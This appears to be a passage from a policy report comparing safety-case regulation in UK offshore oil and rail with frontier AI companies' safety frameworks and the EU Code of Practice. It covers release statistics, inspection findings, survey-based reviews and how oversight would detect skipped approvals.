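The other main measure of offshore safety is the number of hydrocarbon releases, which are unintended escapes of oil, gas or similar substances. An accident like Piper Alpha begins with a large gas leak. In the table, the figures up to 2011 come from Lauder and the later ones from OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025 Quarter 4* (2026).

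| Year | All releases | Significant or major releases |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 226 | 148 |
| 2004 | 265 | 83 |
| 2011 | 126 | 51 |
| 2024 | 92 | 27 |
| 2025 | 67 | 19 |

The more serious releases fell by 44% between 1996 and 2004, but KP3 later found that companies had let their maintenance decline in those years. A director who watched only the number of serious releases would have thought the platforms were becoming safer. Powell found a similar problem with the figures managers did watch, which were often about workplace injuries and gave little warning of a major accident.

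After KP3, the industry began to track verifiers' findings and overdue maintenance on safety-critical equipment as earlier warning signs, alongside releases. In 2010 it also set itself a target of halving releases within three years.

The long-term fall is large, but it is hard to say how much of it is due to safety cases. The target, the new indicators and the inspections after KP3 could all have contributed, as could changes in the number of platforms and the amount of oil and gas they handle. The reporting rules have also changed, and the recent totals include releases that companies had to report only under arrangements from the 2013 EU directive. Excluding those releases, OEUK's figures are 62 in 2024 and 56 in 2025, a fall of 10%, compared with 27% when they are included. *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards* (Moore, 2025) gives HSE's own figure for 2024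 as 57, so the fall may be even smaller.

There were no major releases in 2024 or 2025. OEUK's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026 Quarter 1* (2026) lists 17 releases in the first three months of 2026. One was major: on 22 February, 500 kg of hydraulic oil escaped on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha. The quarterly figures are provisional, and a single major release is not enough to show a trend.

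Inspection scores are less encouraging than the number of leaks. Majid reports in *HSE highlights 'inadequate' offshore isolation practices* that 30% of the 477 scores HSE gave offshore operators in 2024 were "poor, very poor or unacceptable". Moore adds that inspectors found 616 compliance failures on 102 installations, mostly in maintenance and the control of work, and issued 21 improvement notices. HSE inspects poor performers more often, so the average platform may be better than these figures suggest.

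One recurring problem is isolation, which means sealing off equipment and making it safe before anyone works on it. In December 2025, an HSE specialist blamed people for not following procedures, rather than the procedures themselves. But HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) also lists company standards that were lower than HSE's guidance, and electronic systems that encouraged staff to copy and paste risk assessments. Majid adds that the equipment sometimes differed from its recorded design. A worker could therefore follow the procedure exactly and still isolate the wrong section of pipe.

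### The Ladbroke Grove crash

The best-known railway failure under accepted safety cases happened at Ladbroke Grove in west London on 5 October 1999. A Thames Trains driver passed a red signal outside Paddington station and hit a high-speed train coming the other way. The collision and resulting fire killed 31 people. Railtrack had accepted Thames Trains' safety case, and HSE had accepted Railtrack's.

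Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, also led this one. The signal was hard to see, and drivers had passed it at red eight times in the previous six years. Railtrack had failed to convene the expert committee that should have examined how well drivers could see it. The Thames Trains driver had qualified only about two weeks earlier, and Cullen found that the company's training was inadequate.

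Both companies therefore had the kind of problem that a management system should prevent. Thames Trains was responsible for preparing its drivers for the route, and Railtrack for acting on repeated warnings about its own equipment. But the danger was also specific to one signal, while a railway safety case covered a whole company, so HSE could read both safety cases without learning that this signal was much more dangerous than most.

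The Department for Transport says the 2006 regulations (ROGS), which replaced railway safety cases with safety certificates, implemented some of Cullen's recommendations through their rules on safety-critical work. These rules apply to tasks rather than broad job titles, and only people assessed as competent and fit may carry out those tasks.

### What the reviews of the 2006 rail regulations found

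Officials and consultants have evaluated ROGS four times, mostly by asking people in the industry what they think.

| Evaluation | Evidence | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Four surveys with 23 to 28 responses each, and workshops | In the last survey, 70% said safety standards were the same as before |
| 2016 | Survey with 56 responses, and the 2010 results | 71% agreed that ROGS were working well |
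| 2021 | Survey with 32 responses, and a survey of ORR staff | 74% agreed that ROGS provided an effective framework |
| 2025 | Targeted consultation | ORR concluded that ROGS were working well |

The first evaluation, GL Noble Denton's *Monitoring and Evaluation of Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations* (2010), is the most detailed. Most of the companies that answered said that safety certificates had not changed safety, and 6 out of 11 said a certificate cost less than a safety case. The government wanted to maintain safety while reducing bureaucracy, so it could count this as a success. Much of the old safety case had described the management system, which companies still had to have, so these answers do not show that safety cases had achieved nothing.

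The surveys were very small. In 2021, even if the 32 people who replied had been a random sample, the margin of error on the 74% would have been

1.96 × √(0.74 × 0.26 / 32) ≈ 0.15,

or about 15 percentage points either way. They were not a random sample. The Department for Transport and ORR's *Second post implementation review of the Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems* acknowledges that 32 replies from about 350 organisations with duties under ROGS are too few for firm conclusions. Eight of the replies came from consultancies and none from trade unions, metros or heritage railways.

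A safety manager who approves of the regulations may also not know whether people on the night shift follow the company's procedures. Some of the answers to GL Noble Denton bear more directly on this. In the last survey, 8 out of 15 companies said they found it challenging to communicate their safety management system (SMS) to the rest of the organisation, up from 4 out of 12 in the first. More than a third of all respondents agreed that pressure to meet performance targets affected safety.

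Accident figures would not settle how well the two tiers have worked, because by the end of 2003 the railways had installed a system that automatically brakes many trains that pass a red signal. This system would have reduced collisions regardless of any changes to the safety documents.

According to ORR's *Impact of ROGS*, the 2025 review made 11 recommendations. One is to stop requiring annual safety reports from main-line companies, which would save them some work but end one of ORR's regular sources of information about internal audits. Another is to consult on whether a company's SMS should have to take account of human and organisational factors, such as tiredness or a confusing rota leading to mistakes.

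The regulator's inspectors are less satisfied with how companies put the rules into practice. In *Chief Inspector's review*, which covers the year to 2026, Hines complains that companies' checks too often show that safety arrangements "exist on paper" but give little evidence that staff carry them out. Hines gives the example of track workers, who do not always get the protection set out in the plan for their work. Network Rail's performance also varies between regions, much as offshore companies' performance varied between platforms in KP3.

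### How much AI companies' frameworks commit them to

Nobody has published an inspection of AI companies comparable to KP3. The nearest equivalent is an assessment of their documents, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). It scores the published frameworks of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gives supporting quotations and suggested improvements for each score.

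Overall scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the best practice among the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Risk governance | 20% | 75% |
| Risk treatment | 21% | 54% |
| Risk identification | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 17% | 39% |

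The gap is largest for governance. One explanation Stelling and colleagues offer is that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, while methods for analysing the risks of advanced AI are still being developed. If that is right, the company-wide part of the offshore and rail approach should be easier to transfer to AI than the justification of each model.

Most of the companies scored close to zero on looking for previously unidentified risks. All of them scored below 25% on specifying how much risk they would tolerate, often because they used words such as "severe" without defining a way to measure it. Their plans for preventing a loss of control over AI mostly described research they hoped to do. Seven companies scored zero for internal audit.

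Many companies also gave themselves wide discretion, for example by writing that they "may consider" pausing development. A company can hardly break such a promise, so a low score may mean that outsiders cannot check whether a company follows its framework, even if they can see everything it does.

This is becoming a legal problem as well. Stelling and colleagues explain that under California's SB 53, a large developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but it is unclear what would count as a violation. Offshore, a duty holder can commit an offence by departing from its accepted safety case. This rule is enforceable only because the safety case must contain procedures specific enough for a breach to be identified.

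Stelling and colleagues recognise that their scoring involves judgement, that they scored whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that a company may not do what it has written. They also work for SaferAI, which Campos founded, and took their criteria from an earlier framework by Campos and others. A researcher with a different idea of good risk management might have ranked the companies differently.

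The assessment also dates from December 2025, eight months before the Commission could enforce the AI Act. The Frameworks companies have since given the AI Office may be more specific than their published ones, because the Code requires measurable tiers and a clear division of responsibilities.

KP3 shows how much an assessment of documents can miss. If HSE had only read safety cases, it might have given good marks to a company that claimed to be continuously improving. It had to send inspectors to find out that the company had no structure for doing so.

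### The Commission's study of Commitment 8

The European Commission published its study of Commitment 8, on responsibility for systemic risk, on 28 October 2026. The study is about what companies ought to do and does not measure what they have done. It interprets the commitment from its wording, its place in the law and its purpose, and also considers general principles of EU law, such as proportionality and the principle that a rule should have a practical effect.

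The study then compares the commitment with other safety-critical industries and finds best practice from them in all three parts of the commitment. It combines this comparison with the legal analysis to recommend what companies should do first, and provides a detailed checklist for the division of responsibilities.

A checklist could help with some of the weaknesses Stelling and colleagues found. The median score for having an executive in charge of risk was zero, and only Anthropic described such a position in detail. The Code's example arrangement includes such an executive and an internal auditor or similar role.

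The offshore evidence suggests that filling these posts is not enough. The companies in KP3 had data on maintenance and managers responsible for it, but Powell found that many senior managers made too little use of the data and gave maintenance too low a priority. An AI company could similarly appoint a chief risk officer who sees every test result but whose warnings do not delay a release.

### When companies depart from their own frameworks

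When Anthropic agreed to sign the Code in July 2025, it presented the Code's Frameworks as building on the approach of its own Responsible Scaling Policy. It had admitted in October 2024 that it had not followed every detail of that policy. For example, it completed one set of tests three days late. Anthropic said this made little difference to safety, which seems plausible.

The case is useful because the policy was specific enough to make a lapse clear, and because the company looked for lapses and published what it found. A company that never checked would have fewer lapses on its public record. The Code requires all Signatories to look for such lapses in their annual Framework assessments, but does not require them to publish what they find.

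OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident describes a more serious breakdown, because the company did not act on an early warning in time. However, it is unclear whether anyone broke a specific rule in OpenAI's Framework.

A company can also avoid departing from its framework by changing it first. Campos suspects Anthropic did this when it removed insider threats from a security standard ten days before a release. Someone who checked the company's conduct against only the current version of the framework would find that it had complied.

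### How each system would detect the problem

Suppose an offshore operator requires two engineers to approve every permit for dangerous work, and an AI company requires two executives to review test results before a model gets a new tool. When deadlines are tight, one person at each company starts approving alone. A regulator who reads only the companies' documents would not notice, because the written rules have not changed.

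| Way of detecting it | Offshore | Rail | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | HSE visits installations | ORR visits companies | AI Office can demand records and evaluate models, but has no regular programme of visits |
| Audit | Auditors who are independent enough of the SMS | Internal audits, with results in the annual safety report | Framework assessment, which the company can do itself |
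| Outside technical checks | Verifier examines safety-critical equipment | Assessment body examines significant changes | External evaluators test models |
| Worker representatives | Elected safety representatives | SMS must show how they are involved | No specific role |
| Confidential reports | Staff can contact HSE | Staff can contact ORR or a confidential reporting service | Staff can use the AI Office's whistleblower tool |

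An inspector or auditor could find the missing signatures by looking at records. If 5% of the permits had only one signature and the inspector chose ten at random, the chance of finding at least one would be

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

With 50 permits, it would be 92%. Inspectors may not have time for this. In the last survey by GL Noble Denton, railway companies most often reported three to five visits a year from an ORR inspector, and most visits lasted less than a working day. HSE has also looked directly at how companies are run. HSE's *Process safety leadership findings of Energy Division inspection programme* (2025) reports on inspections of a sample of offshore operators between 2022 and 2024, after HSE warned that the industry's safety performance was stagnating.

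The AI Office could check an AI company's approvals too, but only if it asked for the records. So far, it has mostly asked for information after something went wrong.

Technical checks are less likely to help. An offshore verifier might find that a valve closes too slowly, and an external evaluator might find that a model can carry out cyberattacks, but counting signatures is not part of either's job. Verifiers do find many problems within their own field. Lauder's figures for 2009 to early 2011 show around eight to 11 findings of medium importance per installation every three months, although some were about paperwork. For the most serious findings, the verifier writes a letter of reservation or concern to the operator.

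If the engineer added the second signature afterwards, the records would look correct, and probably only a colleague would know. Since 1989, offshore workers have had elected safety representatives who can inspect the installation and take up complaints. Unions also speak to HSE directly. In its minutes of a May 2025 meeting, HSE (2025) recorded that an RMT union representative had brought up maintenance backlogs and fear of raising concerns. Such fear may delay reports from the staff who notice problems first.

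On the railways, *The Railways and Other Guided Transport Systems (Safety) Regulations 2006* require an SMS to show how workers and their representatives are involved at all levels. Hines says workers and representatives play an important role in identifying hazards and challenging unsafe practices. Railway staff can also report concerns in confidence to CIRAS, an independent service that companies join. When CIRAS surveyed its member companies, 99% of respondents said their company dealt well with concerns, but 62% recognised that staff might see this differently. Respondents thought problems with senior managers and immediate supervisors were among the hardest to raise, which would include a supervisor approving permits alone.

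Employees of AI companies have some similar protection, because the Code discourages retaliation against them. But it does not create the role of safety representative, who can raise small problems as part of normal work. An employee who noticed the missing approval could tell a manager, who might be the person responsible, or take the much bigger step of reporting the company to the AI Office over one signature.
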